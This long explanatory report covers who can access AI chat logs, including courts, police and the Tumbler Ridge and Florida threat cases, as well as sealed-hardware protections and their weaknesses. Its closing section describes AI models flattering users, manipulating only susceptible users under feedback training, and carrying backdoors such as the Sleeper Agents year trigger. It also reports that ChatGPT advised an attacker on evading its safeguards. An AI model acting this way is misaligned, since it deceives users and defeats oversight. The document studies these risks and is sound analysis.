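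The vote was 6–3. Chatrie had turned on Google's location history himself, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Court left lower judges to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

*Chatrie* doesn't mention chats, but its reasoning seems to apply to them. Asking an assistant for advice is ordinary, and a chat usually reveals more about someone than two hours of their location data. The government could argue that users choose every word they type, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. That argument is weaker now that the Court has protected data people had agreed to share.

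Police could also search chats in bulk, for example by asking for every account that mentioned a certain bank in the week before a robbery. OpenAI's policy as written would rule this out, because a request must identify the accounts it concerns, but a court could still order OpenAI to comply.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from reporting a user. It also hasn't stopped federal agencies from buying data. In a report declassified in 2023, American intelligence officials acknowledged that their agencies buy large amounts of personal information, including location data, from commercial sellers. There is no public evidence that any agency has bought chat logs, but browser extensions have copied people's chats for a data broker, so agencies may be able to buy them.

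### Europe and China

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. To get these users' data, Irish police need an order authorized by a judge, and police from other countries must usually go through their own government and Ireland's. New EU rules on electronic evidence, which apply from August 2026, are meant to speed this up by letting authorities in one member state send an order directly to a company in another.

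Chinese law requires companies to give police and security agencies the data they request for an investigation. Officials in those agencies approve the requests themselves, without review by an independent judge. This also affects people outside China who use an assistant that stores their chats there.

### How often governments ask

The table shows how many requests OpenAI received. The latest figures are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

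| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Chats and other content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, about one for every ten million weekly users, up from 17 accounts a year earlier. It granted 62 of the 75 requests for content in late 2025 but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for content in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases.

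These figures don't cover lawsuits, phone searches or users whom OpenAI reports to the police on its own initiative. The US government also lets companies report national security requests only as a range, which for OpenAI in late 2025 was 0 to 249.

### Chats in court

The Washington Post found chats cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The real number is probably higher, since much of the evidence from investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. Some users hand over their own chats. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) describes a student who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could work out that he had damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot, then let the police search his phone.

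In another case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm he said social media had done to him, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. His father had asked what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't, and in one chat the teenager asked what his father meant. The chat mainly shows that the remark puzzled him, though one can see why the defense wanted it. His lawyer said the chats had not affected the outcome.

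Lawyers usually have to ask the user for chats before they ask the company. In its rules for lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) says it may object if a lawyer requests an opponent's data without first asking the opponent for it.

Two rulings from February 2026 addressed whether chats can be privileged, meaning protected from disclosure to an opponent in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defense, and the FBI found the results when it searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reason to expect confidentiality, and that his lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

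In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over what she had asked ChatGPT about her lawsuit. She was representing herself, so the judge treated the chats as her preparation for the case, which the other side normally can't see. Neither ruling would help Ines, whose questions about illness and home care have nothing to do with a lawsuit. If she had asked a doctor instead, the law in many places would have protected the conversation.

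Court orders can also affect people who have nothing to do with a case. In 2025, a judge in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other newspapers ordered the company to keep its chat logs, including ones users had deleted. For several months, deleting a chat did not remove it from OpenAI's servers.

The same judge, Ona Wang, later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The newspapers wanted to look for copies of their articles in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI proposed searching the chats and handing over only the relevant ones. In January 2026 a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He found that Wang had adequately explained why the newspapers should get the whole sample, as Ars Technica reported.

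OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, replied in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. OpenAI has a point, because Zaman and Garimella's study showed that a model can infer basic facts about people from logs without names, although the newspapers' lawyers were looking for copied articles, not for facts about users. Kriger has a point too, because the lawyers could not have demanded chats that OpenAI had never stored.

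### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automatic system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it. They decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from OpenAI's head of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). The account's owner later opened a second one, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

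OpenAI then said that its staff no longer need to see a target, a method and a time before they report someone, because users may not mention all three. It also said that mental health experts now help with difficult cases. The company promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who come back. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the first account.

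The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 other people who had been at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says this is false (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The provincial government has also sued. Its attorney general at the time complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

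OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that the law did not require it to warn anyone and that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a particular person. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The log is long enough that it could also contain help, as the plaintiffs claim, and the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around its safeguards.

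OpenAI wanted to keep the chats secret, citing privacy and the continuing police investigation. Corley rejected this on December 3 because neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the press had already published many of the messages. She ordered the documents released on December 8, except for chats about making weapons and a few other details. The province had asked for the log without success before it sued, and the judge made most of it public ten weeks after the suit was filed.

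### An arrest in Florida

In late September 2026, a 30-year-old Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and told it the next morning that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automatic system flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the police, according to the arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed this account. Deputies arrested her at home and charged her with making a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She told them she used AI like a diary.

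Anthropic reported a threat in a Florida woman's Claude "diary" to law enforcement. It was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a headline quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A court may have to decide whether that includes messages to an AI assistant, which a person will read only if a computer flags them.

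In an earlier Florida case, the chats led police to other evidence. OpenAI told the FBI that a user had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. News reports on the later arrest mention no evidence beyond the chat messages.

### Should companies have to report threats?

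The best argument for a legal duty to report is that the company may be the only one to see a warning. Police can also combine the warning with what they already know. Canadian police had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have meant more to them than the same chats meant to a company reviewer, although we can't know whether it would have prevented the attack.

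Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining the companies' safety systems are the ones who profit from them. A legal duty to warn the police would stop companies from weighing a warning against bad publicity.

The most obvious objection is that planned attacks are so rare that even a very good detector mostly flags innocent people. Human review helps, but if a law punished companies for missing an attacker and not for reporting an innocent user, such as a novelist, they would report almost everyone they were unsure about. They couldn't report every user they ban, because Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, presumably mostly for reasons unrelated to violence. It later reversed about 42,000 of those bans on appeal.

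A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may confide in an assistant because they can't face telling a person. If they expect the police to come, they may tell no one, and then the assistant can't suggest that they see a doctor.

American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. These cases are usually easier to judge than threats. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 84% came from matching files against a list of known images, and no such list exists for sincere threats. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material. If it did, a court might treat them as working for the government, and defendants could argue that the police needed a warrant.

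A narrow duty to report seems easier to defend than a broad one. A law could require a report only when a company's own trained reviewers have concluded that a threat is credible and imminent. OpenAI already promises to notify the police in such cases (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). Whether such a law would have covered Tumbler Ridge depends on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, which the two sides dispute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how many users it reports for threats or how many of them turn out to be dangerous, so outsiders can't tell how often the current system makes mistakes.

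### Have states used predictions for control?

In all the cases so far, someone read what a user had written, and none involved a profile that predicted what the user would do next. Some governments have made or sought such predictions, but from other data.

| Record | Data | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Police platform in Xinjiang | Checkpoints, phones, cameras, electricity use, home visits | Police detained thousands of people it flagged |
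| Police list in Chicago | Arrest records | Police singled out people on it |
| Leaked GoLaxy documents | Social media | A company profiled foreign politicians |
| Accounts banned by OpenAI | Social media, transport bookings, police records | Users sought help with surveillance tools |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Commercially available records | The two disagreed about permitted uses |

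Police in Xinjiang, where most people belong to Muslim minorities such as the Uyghurs, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with it and described the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform combined many kinds of data and flagged people for officers to investigate. People could attract police attention by using WhatsApp, using too much electricity or often avoiding the front door.

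In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in part of Xinjiang, according to a Chinese government bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps that they called "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention.

Many of the flags seem to have come from simple rules rather than sophisticated models. It makes little sense to ask how accurate they were, because most of the behavior was lawful and officials had simply decided to treat it as suspicious. The state didn't need good predictions to select people, since it was willing to detain them on bad ones. Chat logs would give a government like this people's explicit statements about religion and politics, instead of inferences from their electricity use.

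Democracies have also used predictions, with less drastic results. From 2013, police in Chicago used arrest records to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that the 426 people on the first version of the list were no more or less likely to become victims than a comparison group, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Police may have used the list mainly to find suspects. The EU now bans some predictions of this kind.

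Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the government, concern influencing people rather than selecting them. Researchers at Vanderbilt University published an account of the documents in 2025. According to that account, GoLaxy had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and had built a system that could write propaganda tailored to particular people. The documents suggest the company had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied that it profiled people psychologically. The documents show what GoLaxy was trying to do, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Companies that sell persuasion tend to exaggerate how well it works, as Cambridge Analytica did.

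OpenAI has repeatedly banned accounts that appeared to belong to people working for Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help planning a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it. It banned more accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These reports are evidence of what officials want. They also show that government employees who describe their government's plans to a foreign assistant reveal them to the company that makes it.

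In early 2026, a dispute began between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said it had no interest in such surveillance. It then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The disagreement over surveillance was mainly about the word "lawful". Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, but until recently, turning millions of scattered records into a profile of each person would have taken a huge staff. Anthropic argued that AI makes this easy and that the law doesn't yet account for the change. The Pentagon replied that Congress and the courts should set the limits, not a supplier. That principle is reasonable, but it offers little protection where Congress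 and the courts have set no limits. The dispute isn't evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude to profile Americans.

### Being watched

Surveillance can also change people's behavior when nobody acts on what it finds. In June 2013, the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), looked at what happened to visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He fitted a model of roughly this form to 32 months of data:

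views = a + b × month + c × (1 after the revelations, 0 before) + d × (months since the revelations)

Here c measures a sudden change in visits and d a change in their trend, and both were negative. Visits dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend became a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern. Nobody had asked the readers to stop, and most of them had surely done nothing wrong.

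Critics have other explanations for the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so traffic would have fallen by the summer anyway. A spike just before the revelations also makes the earlier trend look steeper, which exaggerates the drop. The public statistics available at the time left out visits from mobile phones, so the counts would have fallen as readers switched from computers to phones, even if people were reading as much as ever. The switch to phones could explain a slow decline better than a sudden one, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

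Other studies make a real effect more plausible. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found that Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble fell by a few percent after the revelations. In Stoycheff's experiment *Under Surveillance* (2016), participants read a Facebook post about air strikes, and some first saw a reminder that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made some of them less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular. Because the reminder was randomly assigned, the news can't explain the difference, but the experiment only measured what participants said they would do.

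The effect could be larger for assistants, because people tell them more than they tell a search engine. It could also be smaller, because most users never hear about these cases. No published study appears to have measured whether people confide less in assistants after news of an arrest. If Ines read about the woman in Florida and decided not to ask about the strike ballot, she would have changed her behavior even though no official had read her log or predicted anything about her.

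## How can conversation logs be kept out of others' reach?

A message has to be unencrypted for a language model to answer it, so the text must be readable on some computer, at least briefly. The safest place is the user's own device, but models that fit on a phone are much weaker than the best ones. The next safest is a server built so that even its operator can't read what passes through it. Both options make it harder for a company to notice that a user is planning an attack or is in danger.

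Messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, and the company passes on text it can't read. When someone writes to an AI assistant, the recipient is a model on the company's server, so the company can ordinarily read the message. Cryptographers know ways to compute on encrypted data, but Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that existing privacy techniques either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

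### Keeping less

The simplest protection is to delete logs quickly. If Ines has used an assistant every day for three years and the company deletes chats after 30 days, a thief who copies its files gets less than 3% of what she wrote.

ChatGPT, Claude and some other assistants offer temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. The company still receives these chats as readable text, and OpenAI can keep them for up to 30 days to check for abuse, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026). During that time staff may read them and a court can demand them. A judge can also order a company to stop deleting chats, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

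Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete what the company has learned from it. If an assistant has saved a memory that Ines probably has Parkinson's disease, she may have to delete that memory separately. Users also have to take the company's word that it has deleted anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders generally can't verify a cloud company's promise not to log data, and that an update or an engineer fixing a fault can start logging by accident.

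### Running the model on the user's device

If the model runs on Ines's phone, her questions don't have to leave it, and if they stay there, the company has nothing to sell, lose or hand over. Police can still search the phone, and a thief can steal it. Her chats may also end up in an online backup, and the app may still send data to its developer.

The price is a weaker assistant, mainly because phones have little memory. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. If each takes up half a byte, which is about as far as developers can usually compress them without much loss, then

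memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters / 2

A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory, some of which other apps need, can hold a model with perhaps ten billion parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025 that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters and would need 500 gigabytes.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Models that run on phones are further behind. The gap may not matter to someone who wants a letter reworded, but it does to someone asking whether two medicines interact. Apple prefers to process data on the device but still uses servers for complex reasoning and for tasks that involve operating other software, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

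### Servers their operator can't read

Apple, Google and Meta have all built servers with a sealed area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. The hardware keeps the area's memory separate from the rest of the machine, and administrators can't log in to it. The details differ, but Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes a typical sequence:

1. The user's phone connects through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the message. Meta receives the encrypted message without the address.
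2. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs it with a key tied to the chip. This signed proof of which software is running is called attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log kept by a third company. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the sealed area have.
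5. The model answers inside the sealed area, which encrypts the reply and keeps no copy of the conversation.

The public log makes this system stronger than a privacy policy. If Meta added a line of code that copied every chat, the software's fingerprint would change and phones would stop sending messages. Meta could add the new fingerprint to the log, but then researchers could see that the software had changed and examine it.

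Meta first used this system to summarize WhatsApp messages. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which extends the system to whole conversations with Meta AI (Meta, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*). Google uses its own version, Private AI Compute, for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Confer, an assistant from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, encrypts conversations with a key stored on the user's device (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*). heise online could not establish which model Confer runs, but assumed it was one that anyone can download (heise online, *Confer*).

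Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since Biderman and colleagues found that sealed hardware added a negligible delay with larger models. The main drawback for users is the lack of memory between conversations. Incognito Chat keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, so Ines would have to explain her father's illness every time. Christakis and Swire suggest that memory could be kept on the user's device instead.

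The loss to the company may matter more, since it can't train models on chats it can't read or use them to choose ads. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) proposed a "Sealed Mode" that would rule out both uses for sensitive conversations. A company that relies on advertising for revenue could offer such a mode more easily for a few chats than for all of them.

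### Breaking the seal

Before Incognito Chat launched, the security company Trail of Bits examined Meta's system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. The server took its fingerprint before loading some of its settings, so a dishonest employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message without changing the fingerprint. The attestation also contained nothing unique to each connection, so someone who broke in once could have stolen it and its keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely.

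Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors found the serious flaws before launch, which is reassuring. But they expect other companies to make similar mistakes, and a company that never invites auditors may not discover its own.

Physical attacks are harder to prevent. In *TEE.fail*, researchers attached a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 and let them extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some keys that sign attestations, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). Someone with an attestation-signing key can make an unprotected server pass the phone's check. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

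The company that owns a data center can attach a device to a server, and a government might be able to force it to, but a remote hacker can't. Sealed hardware is therefore much better protection against a curious employee than against a determined data center operator. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that insiders with physical access are a threat. Apple's newest servers, which it runs in Google's data centers, use the Intel technology that the researchers broke. Apple says it doesn't rely on that technology alone and keeps a public record of the hardware, but it was still phasing in some protections during the summer of 2026.

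The relay limits the damage by making it hard to steer a chosen person to a compromised server. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and each conversation goes to a random one. The chance that at least one of 460 conversations reaches the attacker is

1 − 0.999^460 ≈ 37%

So a heavy user has a fair chance of being exposed at some point. But the attacker would get only a small part of what that person wrote, and wouldn't know who had written it unless the text revealed it.

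This anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not combining their records. Relays can also leak information even if the companies keep their records separate. The security company NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through Google's relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who some users were, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the phone apps or the part of the system based on AMD's sealed hardware (NCC Group, 2025).

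Someone watching a user's internet connection may be able to guess the topic of a chat without breaking its encryption. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that does this using the size and timing of the encrypted pieces in which a reply arrives. Several companies have since added protections.

### Statistics instead of logs

Companies also read logs to learn how people use their assistants, which they can do from overall patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model summarize each conversation without private details. It then groups similar summaries and describes each group, leaving out groups with too few users. Staff can learn that many people ask about home care without reading what Ines wrote. However, the model may fail to remove some private details.

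Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds randomness to a calculation so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 users have asked about debt. Each user's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who asked as from someone who didn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε ≈ 1.1. If 400 people asked, the company should receive about

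0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 9,600 = 2,700

"yes" answers. Because it knows the probabilities, it can work backwards:

(0.27 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 4%

The estimate will usually be within 170 people of the true 400. But a "yes" from Ines's phone raises the probability that she asked from 4% to only 11%, since just 300 of the 2,700 "yes" answers are true. The protection weakens if the company repeats the question. If her phone sent five independently randomized answers and all were "yes", the probability would reach 91%.

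Differential privacy protects the statistics, but a court can still demand the logs if the company keeps them. It also doesn't stop anyone from applying a general pattern to a particular person. If the statistics show that most people who ask about both tremors and unpaid leave are looking after a parent, someone with Ines's log can conclude the same about her, even if the statistics never included her data.

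### What users can do themselves

Users can try to write less revealing messages, but they aren't very good at it. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans each read four of 32 short, invented texts. Each text contained clues from which a model could infer one of eight facts about its writer, such as age or occupation. Participants recognized the fact as inferable 48% of the time, while random answers would have scored 40%. The researchers then told them what the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent it.

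| Who rewrote the text | Rewrites that prevented the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, replacing personal details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, making personal details more general | 12% |

Rescriber was built to remove explicit personal details, not for this task. Its percentages cover only the 78% of texts in which it found such details. A model can still infer a lot after those details are removed.

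Most people reworded their texts without removing the clue that gave them away, which worked less often than deleting the clue or making it vaguer. One text mentioned a ghost in the Munich Residenz, along with an executed monarch and ornate halls. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still inferred that the writer was in Munich. A participant prevented this by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man.

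Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a message to hide personal details has already given OpenAI the original, so the rewriting would have to happen on the user's device. A long chat history also contains many clues to the same fact. If three messages each reveal where Ines lives, and each rewrite has an independent 50% chance of hiding it, the chance that all three work is only about 13%. She also can't get useful advice about Parkinson's disease without mentioning it.

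Another approach is to show people what a model can infer about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that did this with the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. Each user chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it flagged as especially sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman was shocked when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated.

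Participants were more comfortable with the company that runs the assistant using the inferences (3.8) than with advertisers (2.6) or outside apps that act on the user's behalf (2.3) doing so. They knew a lot about AI and were willing to upload their histories, so other people may be less comfortable.

Such a display would let Ines correct the entry about her supposed illness, which matters if anyone might use it to select her. But someone who has the log could still make the same inference again. The display would also list her most sensitive traits, so a thief could learn them without reading through the log.

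### Which design protects against whom

The table shows what each party could still get.

| Design | Thief | Company staff | Advertiser | Court | The assistant itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick deletion | Recent chats | Chats not yet deleted | Ads matched to chats, if the company allows it | Chats not yet deleted, and later ones if it bans deletion | The current chat |
| Model on the device | Chats on a stolen, unlocked device | Nothing, unless the app sends data | Nothing, unless the app sends data | Chats on a seized device | Everything the user lets it read |
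| Sealed hardware | Chats on the device, or some from a compromised server | Nothing, unless they break the seal | Nothing from the chat | No stored chats from the company | The current chat |
| Differentially private statistics, with no logs kept | Very little about any one person | Very little about any one person | Group patterns | Very little about any one person | The current chat |
| Rewriting by the user | Less revealing chats | Less revealing chats | Less accurate targeting | Less revealing chats | Less revealing chats |

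None of these designs protects chats from a browser extension like Urban VPN Proxy if the user opens the assistant in a browser. The last column matters because, even if sealed hardware hides a conversation from everyone at Meta, the model still reads it and could use it to influence the user.

### When nobody can see a threat

If the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats had been sealed, OpenAI's staff would have had nothing to review. Companies could still run automatic checks inside the sealed hardware, as Meta does. According to Christakis and Swire, the model refuses some requests, and separate programs check messages and replies for harmful content. Someone who mentions suicide can get a helpline number, and someone who keeps trying to get around the safeguards can temporarily lose access, but nobody at Meta learns that any of this has happened.

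These checks can miss the same things as ordinary ones, such as a real plan presented as fiction. They also can't alert anyone. A company could let the software send a warning when its confidence is high enough, but someone would have to read the chat to filter out the many false alarms, so the conversation would no longer be private. If the warning left out the chat, no one could filter them out, and the police would get them all.

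The same problem arises when the checks run on a phone. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. It dropped the plan the next year, after security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material. Checking conversations would be riskier, because a program that looks for threats has to interpret what people mean. Attestation can prove which program is running, but not that the program won't flag a novelist or a dissident.

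Companies may have another reason to prefer being unable to read chats. Many lawsuits against them depend on what they knew about a dangerous user, and Christakis and Swire argue that such a company is harder to sue on those grounds. They suggest holding it responsible for how it designs the checks instead. That seems reasonable, as long as outsiders can test the checks with realistic conversations before the company uses them.

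The software could offer to connect a person in crisis to a counselor and share the chat only if they agree. This would help people who want help, but it wouldn't expose someone hiding plans for an attack. A careful attacker can already run a downloaded model at home with no checks, so sealed chats would mostly hide people who take no such precautions, like the Florida woman who said she used AI as a diary. If sealed chats were optional, companies would still notice some of these people, but they would also keep reading the chats of everyone who never changed the setting.

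## How can an assistant be kept from steering its user?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules against manipulating users and train their models to follow them. Outside tests can catch steering that is crude or affects many people, but they would not reliably expose a company that wanted to steer its users and hide it, because the company controls the assistant's instructions and training and largely decides what outsiders may examine. Warning users seems to protect them only a little.

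Keeping logs private, even in sealed hardware, doesn't stop an assistant from steering its user. The assistant could still recommend to Ines whichever home-care agency pays the company that runs it.

### Where steering can come from

The quickest way to steer users is through the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally don't see it. The software adds the same block to every conversation, so changing one line affects everyone's next reply without retraining the model.

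This happened three times in 2025 with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about anything from baseball to sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after xAI gave it new instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Those instructions were active for 16 hours.

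People noticed quickly because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X, and these replies were outrageous or wildly off topic. People would be much less likely to notice an assistant that slightly favored one care agency in private chats. Covert arguments hardly moved political opinions in the eight-week experiment, but people choosing between similar products are easier to sway.

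Training can also produce steering that nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened existing safeguards against flattery. Rewarding a model for sales or for time spent chatting could have similar effects.

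Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it and to behave normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. An invented example shows why. Suppose 60% of all users approve of an honest reply. A manipulative reply wins approval from 90% of the susceptible 2% but only 10% of the rest. The approval rates are then

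honest with everyone: 60%

manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

manipulative only with the susceptible: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%

Training for approval therefore favors a model that can tell which users are susceptible, and a profile helps it do that. The company's average rating would rise by less than a point, so it might not suspect anything.

Finally, someone with access to the training process could deliberately give a model a hidden objective. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The trigger could instead be a detail in a user's profile, such as a recent bereavement.

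### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found that the "red lines" and the basic ranking of whose instructions the model follows had not changed (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

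As one of its red lines, OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The previous version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also barred the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing only some viewpoints.

The words "of its own" leave a large gap, because users have more reason to fear the agenda of whoever gives the assistant its instructions. In one of the 2025 examples, a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The assistant should comply, though OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In another, a business doesn't want people to know that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and the approved answer to a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure. The assistant should be honest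 with users by default, but a business can override this with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's usage policies do ban some kinds of deception, and OpenAI can act against the business's account. Asking the assistant about its instructions doesn't help much, since it should normally neither confirm nor deny that confidential ones exist.

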